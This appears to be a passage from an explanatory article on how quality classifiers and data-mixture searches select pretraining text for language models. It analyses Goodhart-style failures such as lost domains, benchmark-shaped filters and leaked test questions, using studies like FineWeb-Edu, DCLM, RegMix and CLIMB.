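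Book-like text held roughly steady until the filter was discarding about 60% of pages, then declined sharply. PubMed-like text followed a similar pattern but began to decline earlier. Both kinds of text declined before the score on the matching benchmark did. For books and LAMBADA, the gap was about 20 percentage points in the share of pages discarded, and it was smaller for PubMed and PubmedQA.

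Gao attributes the delay to the tasks differing somewhat from the collections. A simpler explanation is that while the filter is removing both junk and books, losing the junk can help the score more than losing the books hurts it for a while, so the score should peak some time after the books begin to disappear.

One weakness of the domain test is that its second classifier has only two categories. Anything that makes a training set more like OpenWebText lowers the set's book score, even if the number of book-like pages stays the same. The match in timing is also only a correlation. A direct test would be to put fiction back into the most heavily filtered set, keep the total at 40 GB, and check whether performance on LAMBADA recovers.

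Gao, Biderman and colleagues had earlier seen a similar problem with a different filter. They trained one 1.3-billion-parameter model on 40 GB of raw English Common Crawl and another on 40 GB of CC-100, a filtered version. The makers of CC-100 had scored text with a language model trained on Wikipedia and discarded whatever it predicted either very badly or very well. The CC-100 model was more accurate on LAMBADA, at 49.7% against 43.8%. But its loss was higher on a test drawn from all 22 sources of the Pile, at 1.33 bits per byte against 1.13, and the gap was widest on material such as computer code and mathematics. The team hypothesized that the filter had severely limited the diversity of the text.

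Diversity may not fully explain that result. The raw-text model also had the lower loss on the Pile's copy of English Wikipedia, the source the filter was built around, but the CC-100 model did better on WikiText, another test made from Wikipedia articles. Differences in formatting may explain part of the gap.

### Which kind of Goodhart failure

Gao speculates that the decline is an example of regressional Goodhart, the kind that comes from noise in the proxy. The paper's results fit the extremal or causal kind better, though this is an interpretation that the paper does not argue for.

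Leo Gao and colleagues noted in their 2022 study of reward models that independent, normally distributed noise cannot turn the gains from stricter selection into losses. The fall in the 2021 experiment must therefore have come from another kind of noise or another kind of failure.

A heavy-tailed error could produce a fall in performance, but it would not explain the missing books. If the classifier's errors were unrelated to subject or style, a good novel would survive as often as an equally good news article. Gao instead describes a consistent bias towards pages that superficially resemble the good examples.

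An invented example shows that the pattern can arise without noise. Suppose 70% of the pool is junk that always scores 0.05, 15% is fiction that always scores 0.4, and 15% is news that always scores 0.9. Applying Gao's threshold rule gives the following mix.

| α | Pages discarded | Junk in the kept text | Fiction | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 61% | 16% | 23% |
| 3 | 76% | 39% | 15% | 46% |
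| 5 | 87% | 19% | 11% | 70% |
| 8 | 92% | 4% | 5% | 91% |

The discard rates are close to Gao's, and the share of fiction barely changes at first and then falls sharply, much as book-like text did in the experiment. Going from α = 1 to α = 3 replaces junk with news, with almost no loss of fiction. Going from 5 to 8 removes most of the remaining junk but also more than half of the fiction. Scores on a test that depends on fiction would peak early, while scores on one that depends on news would keep improving, which could explain why Gao's tasks had different best settings.

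This fits the description of extremal failure. The classifier is a reasonable guide among ordinary web pages, where a higher score mostly means less junk, but a poor one among pages that already score well, where a higher score mostly means fewer novels and medical papers. Demski and Garrabrant compare the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolating within known data and extrapolating beyond it.

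The failure could also be called causal. Mild filtering makes the kept text more like OpenWebText2 and also produces better models, but the resemblance may not be what improves them. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), a later study of such classifiers, supports this. It found that filtering raises benchmark scores, but not because the kept text is closer to the good examples. If so, a developer who selects for resemblance is pursuing something that accompanied the improvement without causing it.

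Manheim and Garrabrant provide the best defence of Gao's label. They consider a measure that depends on both the goal and a factor that the person selecting has overlooked, which here would be the style of pages popular on Reddit. If that factor varies in the same way as the noise the person had assumed, they class the result as a worse case of regressional failure. But even this case only weakens the gains, so it cannot explain a fall.

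The label matters because it suggests a remedy. A more accurate classifier would reduce noise, but the loss of whole domains calls for a wider range of good examples. That can leave the classifier not sensitive enough, as Gao, Biderman and colleagues found when filtering web pages for the Pile. They tried using all of the Pile's sources as good examples, from legal opinions to chat logs, then went back to OpenWebText2 alone.

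## Quality classifiers and what they select

Leo Gao's 2021 filter scored web pages by their resemblance to text popular on Reddit, a standard chosen without using benchmarks. Developers still filter with small classifiers trained on examples of the text they want. But some now choose those examples, or the cut-off score, by training models on the filtered text and comparing their benchmark results, so benchmarks indirectly shape the training data.

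### Choosing a good set by its scores

To build DCLM-Baseline, Li and colleagues cleaned and deduplicated Common Crawl, ranked the remaining pages with a fastText classifier and kept the top 10%. The classifier's negative examples were random pages from the pool. To choose the positive examples, the team trained a classifier on each of several collections, trained a model on the pages each classifier selected, and compared the models mainly on Core, a group of 22 benchmarks that give steady results even for small models. The Core score is the average accuracy across these benchmarks, with each accuracy rescaled so that random guessing scores zero.

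| Good set | Core score |
|---|---|
| Reddit ELI5 and OpenHermes-2.5 | 41.0 |
| A mix like the one used for GPT-3 | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 |

ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five") is a Reddit forum where people answer questions in simple terms. OpenHermes-2.5 is a collection of instructions and answers, mostly written by language models. Together they beat Wikipedia by more than five points, though few editors would rank either above an encyclopaedia. OpenWebText2, the good set in Gao's experiment, came last.

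Luck probably doesn't explain the result. If the four sets were equally good, the highest score would average only about one standard deviation of noise above the mean, and the team chose the Core tasks for their low noise. A more likely explanation is that both winning collections consist of questions followed by answers, as many benchmarks do. Clear explanations may also be good training text for any purpose, and the Core scores cannot separate the two effects.

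Choosing one good set out of a handful has a large effect because the classifier then applies that choice to billions of pages, even though the selection itself looks like weak optimisation. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* describes a longer search, in which the team repeatedly tested hand-picked candidates against benchmarks, but even a few dozen would be a small number. If the winning set scored well partly because it looks like a test, the classifier will favour test-like pages throughout the pool. Core is also no longer a held-out test for DCLM-Baseline, since it helped determine what the dataset contains.

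### FineWeb-Edu's educational score

Penedo and colleagues asked Meta's large language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct to rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and used these ratings in place of a ready-made set of good pages. Under the prompt, a page earns its first point for some basic information on an educational topic, its third for introducing ideas from the school curriculum coherently, and its fifth for being perfectly suited to teaching children. The team told the model to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts.

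The team then trained a much smaller model on 410,000 of the ratings to predict each page's rating from its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's content. On the other 50,000, the model identified pages rated at least 3 with an F1 score of 82%. F1 combines the share of the model's picks that were right with the share of qualifying pages it found. Scoring all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, the team's general web dataset, took 6,000 H100 hours. The pages whose scores rounded to 3 or more became FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the original.

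The team compared the two datasets by training 1.71-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens of each. FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while reaching that score with Matrix, the next-best public dataset on that test, took about 300 billion.

Benchmarks influenced FineWeb-Edu through its filtering threshold. The team trained models at several thresholds and chose 3 as the best compromise between tests of knowledge and reasoning and other tests such as HellaSwag. The prompt is also linked to the benchmarks, perhaps by accident, because it favors material that would help teach school subjects. The large improvement on ARC's science questions is therefore not surprising.

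The classifier also increased the share of the dataset about education, history, culture and politics, and reduced the share about business, finance, law, entertainment and travel. Penedo and colleagues measured the effect on their models with perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so lower values mean better prediction.

| Test text | Perplexity, FineWeb model | Perplexity, FineWeb-Edu model |
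|---|---|---|
| Research papers from arXiv | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia on mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Wikipedia on sports and recreation | 11.3 | 14.7 |
| Wikipedia on the arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |
| General Common Crawl text | 14.5 | 18.3 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |

The three Wikipedia rows are the most informative, because articles in one encyclopaedia are written to similar standards. Training on FineWeb-Edu made the model better at predicting articles on mathematics and worse at predicting those on sport and entertainment, so the filter selected by subject as well as by quality. People ask language models about films, football, contracts and holidays. Perplexity is only an indirect sign of how well a model would answer such questions, but the averages on MMLU and ARC do not show this loss.

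### A score based on a ratio

A quality classifier's score sounds like a measure of how closely a page resembles the good set. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, which its team revised in June 2026, shows that it measures something slightly different. Let g(x) be the probability of document x under the good set and p(x) its probability under the pool. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of documents from each and separates them as well as possible, its score is

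s(x) = g(x) / (g(x) + p(x))

This score rises with the ratio r(x) = g(x)/p(x), so a document can score well because it is common in the good set or because it is rare in the pool. Suppose type A pages make up 10% of both the good set and the pool, while type B pages make up 1% of the good set and 0.1% of the pool. Type A has a ratio of 1 and a score of 0.5. Type B has a ratio of 10 and a score of 0.91, so the filter ranks it higher even though it is ten times rarer in the good set.

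The researchers tested the consequences with models of 350 million parameters. Their pool was RedPajama-V2, a large web dataset, and their good sets included OpenOrca (instructions with model-written answers), KnowledgePile (web pages gathered for their factual content), OpenWebMath (mathematical web pages), and the ELI5 and OpenHermes pair. They retained different fractions of the pool, always enough to train without repeating text.

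Accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose as the filter became stricter, except with OpenWebMath, where the strictest filtering lowered accuracy, probably because the text became too specialised. The researchers also measured each model's loss on the good set. As filtering became stricter, this loss fell and then rose, and the lowest point often came at quite mild filtering. If the filter worked by finding text like the good set, the loss should have fallen steadily. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, models trained on strictly filtered text predicted the good set worse than a model trained on the whole pool did.

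For an ideal model, the loss on the good set equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the good set and the kept text, so a rising loss would mean that the kept text is moving away from the good set. Models of this size are not ideal, so the loss only approximates that distance.

One good set, ARC-Easy's own questions, gave no U-shape. With it, stricter filtering improved both accuracy and loss, and accuracy on ARC-Easy was higher than with any other good set.

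### Which good examples count

An invented example shows how the U-shape arises. Suppose the pool is 33% junk, 60% everyday articles, 6% explanations and 1% question-and-answer pages, while the good set is 50% everyday articles, 30% explanations and 20% question-and-answer pages. Dividing each type's share of the good set by its share of the pool gives 0 for junk, 0.83 for articles, 5 for explanations and 20 for question-and-answer pages, so a filter removes the types in that order as it gets stricter.

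| Share of the pool kept | Junk | Everyday articles | Explanations | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 60% | 6% | 1% |
| 67% | 0% | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 7% | 0% | 0% | 86% | 14% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Removing the junk leaves more room for every type of good text, so the loss on the good set falls. Cutting further removes the everyday articles, which make up half the good set, and the loss rises. The share of question-and-answer pages never falls, so a benchmark of school questions could keep improving. If the good set consisted only of such questions, as ARC-Easy does, the loss on it would fall throughout.

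The researchers found this pattern in KnowledgePile. They sorted its documents into ten equal groups by classifier score and measured the loss on each group. As the filter became stricter, the loss fell steadily on the top group and rose sharply on the bottom group. Averaging these opposite trends produces the U-shape. The top groups were also closer to ARC-Easy in the embedding space. Further training on the top tenth of KnowledgePile improved a 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, but the same amount of training on the full set did not.

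A short formula describes this hidden filtering of the good set. A filter that keeps every document with a ratio of at least τ produces text with the density

w(x) · g(x), where w(x) is proportional to 1/r(x) if r(x) ≥ τ, and zero otherwise

Since p(x) = g(x)/r(x) by the definition of the ratio, the filtered text is a reweighted version of the good set. Good examples with ratios below τ get no weight, and those just above τ get the most. In the invented example, at a filtering rate of 7%, the share of explanations in the filtered text is 2.9 times their share in the good set, and the share of question-and-answer pages is 0.7 times theirs.

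According to *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, this reweighting helps because the pool is so noisy that good examples resembling it are probably the worse ones. That is plausible for a very noisy pool, but the ratio also penalises types of page that are common on the web because people care about their subjects. Gao's filter had a related problem with fiction and medical papers.

The researchers compared the classifier with CRISP, a method that samples the pool to match the good set's mix of topics. With OpenOrca as the good set, CRISP gave lower loss on OpenOrca, but the classifier gave higher benchmark accuracy. With ARC-Easy as the good set, CRISP gave higher accuracy. So matching the good set closely worked best when the good set was also the test, while the classifier's distortion helped otherwise.

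The researchers also tested whether training on filtered text can beat training on the good set itself. OpenOrca is too small for pretraining, so they used a classifier to select the 20% of the pool most like it and treated that as a much larger good set. A model trained directly on this set reached 50.1% accuracy. They then trained a second classifier with the larger set as its good set, and a model trained on the top 1% it selected reached 53.8%.

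This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because it may mainly show that keeping 1% of the pool works better than keeping 20%. Every document in the large good set came from the same 20% of the pool, so a perfect second classifier would give them all the same ratio, 5, and could not rank them. The real classifier did rank them, probably by how strongly they showed the traits the first classifier had selected for.

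Projections of the embeddings suggest that stricter filtering moves the kept text towards the benchmarks for all the good sets, but towards different ones, with KnowledgePile closer to ARC and OpenOrca closer to MMLU. No good set was best on every task, though the ELI5 and OpenHermes pair did well on all of them, consistent with what Li and colleagues found. The shift towards the benchmarks is not perfectly regular, since the highest-scoring pages were often not the closest to the target, even when the classifier had been trained on the benchmark's own questions.

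### Does the score measure quality?

The same researchers propose a quality test called data-conditioning, which needs no benchmark. Dataset A is better conditioned than dataset B if a model trained on A predicts B at least as well as a model trained on B does. This can happen because real training is limited, and a model may learn faster from orderly text. With perfect training it would practically never happen, because nothing should prepare a model for B better than B itself.

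To check the test, the researchers made text of known quality by scrambling the tokens in some documents. A model trained on text with fewer scrambled documents usually predicted the more scrambled text better than a model trained on the more scrambled text itself. This did not hold for models trained on text with no scrambling. The pattern changed little across models from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, so small models may be enough to run the test.

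The researchers scored the pool with a classifier, using OpenOrca as the example of good text, and divided it into bands by score. Models trained on some of the middle bands predicted text in the top 5% better than models trained on that top 5%. The researchers suggest that the middle bands may be more diverse, and conclude that the score reflects style and subject more than quality.

Data-conditioning is a demanding definition of quality, and a dataset can fail it without being bad. A collection of excellent mathematics might prepare a model poorly to predict forum posts, but few developers would consider that a problem. The failure does show that the scores do not rank pages on a single scale from dirty to clean, so a higher cut-off selects different text, which may or may not be better.

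A classifier can learn features that are irrelevant to quality. Documents in OpenOrca are shorter than those in the pool, and the classifier learned to give short documents high scores. The bias persisted when the researchers adjusted the lengths of the positive examples, and disappeared only when they also used shorter documents as negative examples.

The paper's title gives the favourable reading of these findings, which is that a classifier can improve a model by removing noise, even if its score is a poor guide to quality among the pages that remain. The researchers therefore recommend using classifiers to discard bad text at scale and advise against searching for a tiny "golden" subset. A small, good set lacks the variety needed for pretraining, but it can help identify bad text in a large pool that has it.

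Noise removal probably explains much of the gain from mild filtering of a raw pool, but two observations suggest it doesn't explain all of it. In the projections, the lowest-scoring tenth of the pool differed considerably from one classifier to another, which would be odd if they were all finding the same junk. FineWeb had also been cleaned several times before Penedo and colleagues applied the educational classifier, so it had less noise left to remove. The 11-point gain on ARC at that stage more likely came from a change of subject matter.

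### Rewriting pages in Wikipedia style

If a classifier responds to style, changing a page's style should change its score. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested this on 100,000 random pages from FineWeb. They had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, rewrite each page in the style of a Wikipedia article, with instructions to keep every fact, add nothing new and stay within about 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia.

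| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 0.30 |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | 0.43 |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 0.41 |

Some pages gained far more than the average. The score for a review of a chocolate and rose tea went from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3 and would get the page into FineWeb-Edu. A blog post inviting readers to answer a haiku went from −0.04 to 1.79. The score for a classroom exercise on binary code, which was already educational, barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.15. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz sorted FineWeb pages into 26 subject areas, and the rewritten versions scored higher on average in every area.

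The paper gives two figures for how often rewriting turns a rejection by FineWeb-Edu's classifier into an acceptance. The abstract gives about 7%, and the results section gives 6% at the usual threshold of 3. The 6% figure is probably right because the results section is more specific. Six percent is a large share for a filter that normally keeps only about 9% of its input, counted in tokens. The results section also gives 5% for NemoCurator Nemotron and just over 7% for NemoCurator Mixtral.

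Some reversals are reasonable, because the rating prompt rewards clear and coherent writing, and rewriting removes clutter as well as changing the tone. Other teams deliberately rewrite web pages in Wikipedia style to improve their training data. The tea review is a clearer error, because its new headings and formal tone add nothing a pupil could learn. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not train models on the rewritten pages, so the harm from such errors is unknown. They point out that someone could exploit the weakness to plant text in training data, which would be an adversarial form of Goodhart's law.

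Part of the problem lies in the ratings the classifier learned from. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked master's students to rate 100 pages with FineWeb-Edu's prompt, three students to a page. Their ratings averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a close relative of the model that Penedo and colleagues used. But the 100 pages came from those whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller. A developer could correct for a constant gap by raising the threshold, so the gap does damage only if it is wider for some kinds of page than for others, which can't be determined from an average.

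### Filtering for good writing

Developers can also select for good writing directly. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) did this for a family of French and English models, partly to avoid specialising the models in benchmarks. They had Llama 3.1 70B label 500,000 documents as low, medium or high quality based on accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness. They then trained a smaller classifier on these labels and used it to score the rest.

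In a trial with 1.5-billion-parameter models, the top 10% of English pages by this score and FineWeb-Edu gave the best averages on five benchmarks, so the team used both. The full-sized models scored below most others of similar size on benchmarks, but a language-model judge tended to rate their text higher in both languages. This suggests that benchmark scores don't always match writing quality. The evidence is limited, because the models differed from their rivals in much more than filtering, and the judge may share the biases of the language model that labelled the training data.

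Godey and colleagues also found that quality classifiers give very high scores to benchmark questions that have leaked onto the web. When DCLM's classifier is used to keep the top 5% of documents, a model becomes about 20 times as likely to see a leaked question during training. This is the largest increase possible when keeping 5% of the data, so almost all the leaked questions must have passed the filter. A classifier that favors clear questions and answers will also select test questions, even if its developers don't intend to cheat. Leaks do not seem to explain DCLM-Baseline's own results, since its scores on MMLU and HellaSwag held up when Li and colleagues removed the matching passages, but developers who filter this strictly have more reason to check for leaks.

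## Searching for the data mixture that scores best

A quality classifier scores pages one at a time. Developers must also decide how much of the training text comes from each kind of source. For years they mostly set these proportions by judgement, but now an algorithm can search for them.

### From small trials to one large run

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) set out the basic method in *RegMix*. They divided their pool into 17 groups, one for each source in the Pile that they could use without copyright problems. They drew 512 random sets of proportions and trained a tiny model (1 million parameters) on 1 billion tokens of each mixture. They gave each model a single score and fitted a predictor that estimates the score from the proportions. The predictor adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, so it can learn, for example, that a source helps only in small amounts.

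The predictor can rate a million untried mixtures in under ten seconds. Liu and colleagues averaged the 100 mixtures it rated best and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens in the averaged proportions. The 512 trials took about 2% as much computation as that run.

The score was the loss on Pile-CC, the Pile's sample of Common Crawl. Every model predicted the same test text, so a mixture could not score well just by containing easy text. The team chose this loss after training 64 larger models on random mixtures and comparing their losses with their benchmark results. The loss on Pile-CC tracked the benchmarks best, although the team had expected the loss on Wikipedia to do so. Benchmarks therefore influenced the search slightly, through the choice of one loss out of 17.

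The final model averaged 47.3% on 14 benchmarks, compared with 45.1% for a model trained with the proportions the Pile's makers chose. Scores rose on eleven benchmarks, including HellaSwag (by 6.8 points), LAMBADA (4.4) and PiQA (4.3). The score on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, did not change. Scores fell by 0.6 points on ARC-Challenge and by 2.6 on MultiRC, a reading test.

Most of the average gain came from using more web text. Pile-CC made up 87% of the mixture the search found, and a model trained on Pile-CC alone had an average score of 46.8%. When the team repeated the comparison with five runs per mixture and nine benchmarks, the mixture from the search scored 0.3 points higher than Pile-CC alone, about as much as scores varied from run to run.

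### Searching in rounds

Random trials waste effort on poor mixtures, so Diao, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched in rounds in *CLIMB*, an Nvidia project. They also made their own groups, because web text does not come sorted by subject. They sorted pages into 1,000 clusters by their embeddings, dropped the clusters that quality classifiers rated poorly, and merged the remaining 240 into 16. Adding five ready-made collections, including FineWeb-Edu, brought the total to 21 groups and 800 billion tokens.

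In the first round they tried 64 mixtures, further training a 350-million-parameter model on each. They fitted a predictor to the results, ranked the untried mixtures, and picked 32 at random from near the top for the second round. They refitted the predictor to all 96 results, tried 16 more mixtures, and refitted it again to choose the final one. A mixture that the predictor overrates is likely to reach the next round, where training a model on it reveals the error.

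The target was performance on validation questions from PIQA, ARC-Easy and HellaSwag. The team tested the final models on separate questions from those three benchmarks and on three other benchmarks not used in the search. The table compares 1-billion-parameter models trained for a further 40 billion tokens on either equal shares of the 21 groups or the mixture found by the search.

| Benchmark | Part in the search | Equal shares | Searched mixture | Gain |
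|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | Target | 74.05 | 75.78 | 1.73 |
| ARC-Easy | Target | 70.24 | 72.97 | 2.73 |
| HellaSwag | Target | 62.90 | 66.01 | 3.11 |
| ARC-Challenge | Held out | 37.12 | 40.98 | 3.86 |
| WinoGrande | Held out | 60.77 | 63.32 | 2.55 |
| SIQA (social reasoning) | Held out | 42.48 | 43.37 | 0.89 |

The average gain was 2.5 points on the target tasks and 2.4 on the held-out tasks, so nearly all of the improvement carried over. The largest held-out gain, on ARC-Challenge, is the least surprising because that benchmark consists of harder questions from the same collection as ARC-Easy. Without ARC-Challenge, the average held-out gain is 1.7 points.

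Diao and colleagues trained their model on the mixture for 400 billion tokens and compared it with Meta's Llama-3.2-1B on 12 benchmarks. Their model led by an average of 4.1 points on the three target tasks and 1.3 on the other nine. It trailed by 1.2 points on RACE, a reading test, and by 3.9 on LAMBADA. This pattern is what one would expect if part of the gain were specific to the target tasks, but the search may not explain it, because the two models differ in much more than their data mixtures.

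### Three layers of proxy

The developer wants a large model with broad capability, but the search maximises the output of a predictor. Let x be the proportions, f(x) the prediction, s(x) the small model's score on the target, S(x) the large model's score on the target, and B(x) the large model's broad capability, imagined on the same scale. The total error is then

f(x) − B(x) = [f(x) − s(x)] + [s(x) − S(x)] + [S(x) − B(x)]

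The bracketed terms are the errors from using the predictor in place of the small model, the small model in place of the large one, and the target tasks in place of broad capability. An error can lead the search to the wrong mixture only if it varies with the proportions, because an error that is the same for every mixture leaves the mixtures' ranking unchanged.

More trials reduce the predictor's error. Liu and colleagues tested their predictor on 256 new mixtures, again with tiny models. The predicted and actual orders had a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. For the same amount of computation, many short trials worked better than fewer long ones. Some error remains, and it probably makes the best prediction out of a million too optimistic, just as noise inflates the top score among 100 noisy datasets. Averaging the top 100 mixtures reduces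 this effect.

Running more trials of the same size shows more precisely which mixture suits a small model, but it doesn't reduce the error caused by differences between small and large models. To reduce that error, a developer has to use larger models or train them for longer. In the RegMix experiment the error was small. The predictor's ranking of 64 mixtures had a correlation of 0.97 with the results of models a thousand times larger than those in the trials. But the team did not have the resources to check the ranking beyond 1 billion parameters, and other methods have been less stable. Liu and colleagues point out that an earlier method, DoReMi, gave Pile-CC 67% of the mixture when its small model had 280 million parameters, and less than 20% when it had 1 billion.

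The best mixture can also change with the amount of training. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey of the field. Predictable text such as code and mathematics speeds up learning when data is scarce, but its benefit fades as training continues, and varied web text becomes more valuable. One method in the survey, AutoScale, treats the loss as a sum of terms that shrink as each group receives more tokens. A simplified version with two groups and invented exponents is

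L = (xN)^(−0.5) + ((1 − x)N)^(−0.25)

where N is the total amount of text, x is the share of mathematics, which the model learns quickly, and 1 − x is the share of web text. The loss is lowest with 65% mathematics when N = 1, 51% when N = 25 and 26% when N = 10,000. A developer who found the best share at N = 1 and used it for a run 25 times longer, the increase in the RegMix experiment, would train on too much mathematics.

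More trials and larger models can help the search find mixtures that score well on the target, but they can't correct a target that leaves out important abilities. Chen and colleagues warn that a validation set that is biased or covers few kinds of task is likely to mislead the search and produce a mixture that is hard to reuse elsewhere. They also note that a search aimed at one domain will shift the mixture toward that domain and away from others.

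The Pile's makers gave 33% of its text to scientific preprints, program code, mathematics exercises and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers. The RegMix search gave these four sources 0.1% in total. None of the 14 benchmarks tests programming or mathematics, partly because models of this size score close to zero on mathematical word problems. The results therefore could not have shown whether the new mixture made the model worse at either. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an optimised mixture may underrepresent some domains and make models perform poorly in them.

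### Mathematics and code as targets

Small models are a problem again when the target includes mathematics and code, because they can hardly do either. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple Searching from Training*, argue that searches based on tiny models therefore often fail for these subjects. They tested briefly trained models instead. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 96 mixtures for 50 billion tokens each, and checked how well much shorter trials predicted how the mixtures ranked.

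| Tokens per trial | Rank correlation, general tests | Code | Mathematics | Mathematics, best quarter of mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.85 | −0.20 |
| 4 billion | −0.24 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| 8 billion | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| 12 billion | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Across the full range of mixtures, the shortest trials predicted mathematics scores well but general ability scores badly. The mixtures were probably hard to rank on general ability because their scores barely differed. Those that the team compared in detail all averaged between 58% and 60% on the general ability tests.

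For mathematics, the shortest trials distinguished mixtures with plenty of good mathematics from those with little, but did not show which of the best mixtures was better. Correlations usually weaken among the top items, but with normally distributed errors, a correlation of 0.85 would fall only to about 0.6 in the best quarter. Selecting a mixture requires comparing the best ones, so a high correlation over the whole range can be falsely reassuring.

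Li, Zhao and colleagues found a way to run realistic trials with less training. They trained one model on each of seven datasets, always mixed with general text, and then averaged the models' parameters in the proportions they wanted to test. They used each merged model as a proxy for a model trained on that mixture, so testing a new mixture required no further training. With 210 billion training tokens in total, this method predicted the ranking of the 96 mixtures about as well as ordinary trials that used 1,344 billion.

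The mixture chosen this way raised the average mathematics score from 9.6% to 15.8% and the code score from 18.3% to 22.5%, compared with a simple baseline mixture. Broadening the target barely lowered the general score, which fell from 59.0% to 58.8%. But all nine benchmarks belonged to the target, so the experiment did not measure the effect on other abilities.

It also gives weak evidence that a search can go on too long. The chosen mixture improved as the number of merged models rose from 56 to 224 but got worse at 448, which the team thinks may reflect overfitting to noise. However, when they trained models with 8 billion parameters on the same mixtures, the mixture from 448 trials had the best average rank. At both sizes, it was better at code and worse at mathematics than the mixture from 224 trials, so which mixture is better depends on how one weighs the two subjects. When Diao and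 colleagues doubled their search from 112 to 224 trials, scores rose by 0.7 points on the target tasks and 0.8 on the held-out ones.

The four searches with merged models gave general text weights of 2%, 27%, 22% and 45%, yet the mixtures had fairly similar average ranks. When very different mixtures do about equally well on the target, a developer can choose the most varied one without losing much performance on it.

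### Tests outside the target

In *FastMix*, Tan, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a single small model and adjust the proportions of the data sources as it learns, raising a source's share when a training step on that source also lowers the loss on the target. They warn that a search guided only by validation results can fit the quirks of the validation data. To counter this, they add a penalty proportional to the sum of x log x over all sources, where x is each source's share. The penalty is smallest when the shares are equal, so it favors variety. They also include the training loss in the objective so that the search does not depend only on the validation data.

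They tested their mixtures on tasks outside the target. When they used the loss on Pile-CC as the target, their mixture averaged 48.2% on 14 benchmarks, the highest of the methods they compared. The search took 1.3 hours on one graphics chip. They also tuned a mixture for mathematics in a later stage of training and tested it on coding and science questions. It averaged 65.4, 5.5 points above the next-best method. These results suggest that tuning for a narrow target can produce a mixture with wider benefits, at least for related subjects. A test on fiction or conversation would be more demanding, because they have less in common with mathematics than coding and science do.

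A good mixture for one pool of data may also be wrong for another. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CAUSALMIX* that the best proportions for fine-tuning, the later training of a model on example answers, depend on the quality and difficulty of the available data. Their predictor therefore uses measurements of the pool as well as the proportions. If a developer replaces a poor collection of code with a good one, the old evidence about how much code to use may no longer apply.

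### The case for an explicit target

A developer has to choose proportions, even if the choice is to use every source equally or in proportion to its size. Chen and colleagues describe both of these options as strong baselines that need almost no computation, so a search has to beat them to justify the computation it uses. Expert judgement is not clearly safer. In the RegMix experiment, the experts' mixture did worse on the benchmarks than plain web text, although the benchmarks did not cover some of the subjects that the experts had provided for.

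Searching can also identify text that is useful even though its subject matter doesn't suggest it. When Diao and colleagues searched for the best mixture for MMLU's science and engineering questions, the group most similar to the questions, which contained mainly physics text, received 36% of the weight. A less similar group, covering biology, astronomy and climate, received 61%. A method based on similarity alone would have ranked the two groups in the opposite order.

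The strongest argument for an explicit target is that other people can inspect it. Anyone can see that the CLIMB search used three benchmarks and that the RegMix search left out code, whereas a classifier's preference for a certain style may go unnoticed for years. A mixture also has only about 20 proportions to examine, while selecting single documents takes billions of decisions. A developer who dislikes the result can add a coding test to the target and search again, or set a minimum share for code. Chen and colleagues report that many methods already include minimum shares to keep the data varied.

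## Ranking web pages by similarity to benchmark questions

In July 2025, David Mizrahi and colleagues at Apple introduced benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR) in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*. BETR keeps the web pages most similar to example questions from benchmarks. It therefore selects individual pages, whereas a search over mixtures adjusts about 20 proportions and treats every page within a group alike. Users of BETR have to choose the benchmarks, but they don't have to define what makes a page good.

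Mizrahi and colleagues used two sets of benchmarks, Core and Noncore. The Core set has ten: MMLU, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, LAMBADA, PIQA, WinoGrande, SciQ (science questions), and TriviaQA and WebQuestions (factual questions without answer options). It is different from the Core group of 22 benchmarks that Li and colleagues used to build DCLM-Baseline. The Noncore set has 39 other benchmarks, including law school admission questions, arithmetic problems and reading tests.

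### From questions to a filter

BETR first uses an existing model to compute embeddings of the benchmark examples and of a sample of 10 million web pages, less than 0.1% of the pool. Each benchmark example is a short document containing a question and its answer. When targeting Core, the team took equal numbers of examples from each benchmark so that the largest would not dominate. They used only training questions, except for LAMBADA, which has none. For LAMBADA, they used a third of the test questions as targets and tested their models on the rest.

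A program then ranks the 10 million pages by their similarity to each of more than 14,000 examples. Each page therefore has one rank per example, and a scoring rule combines these ranks into one number.

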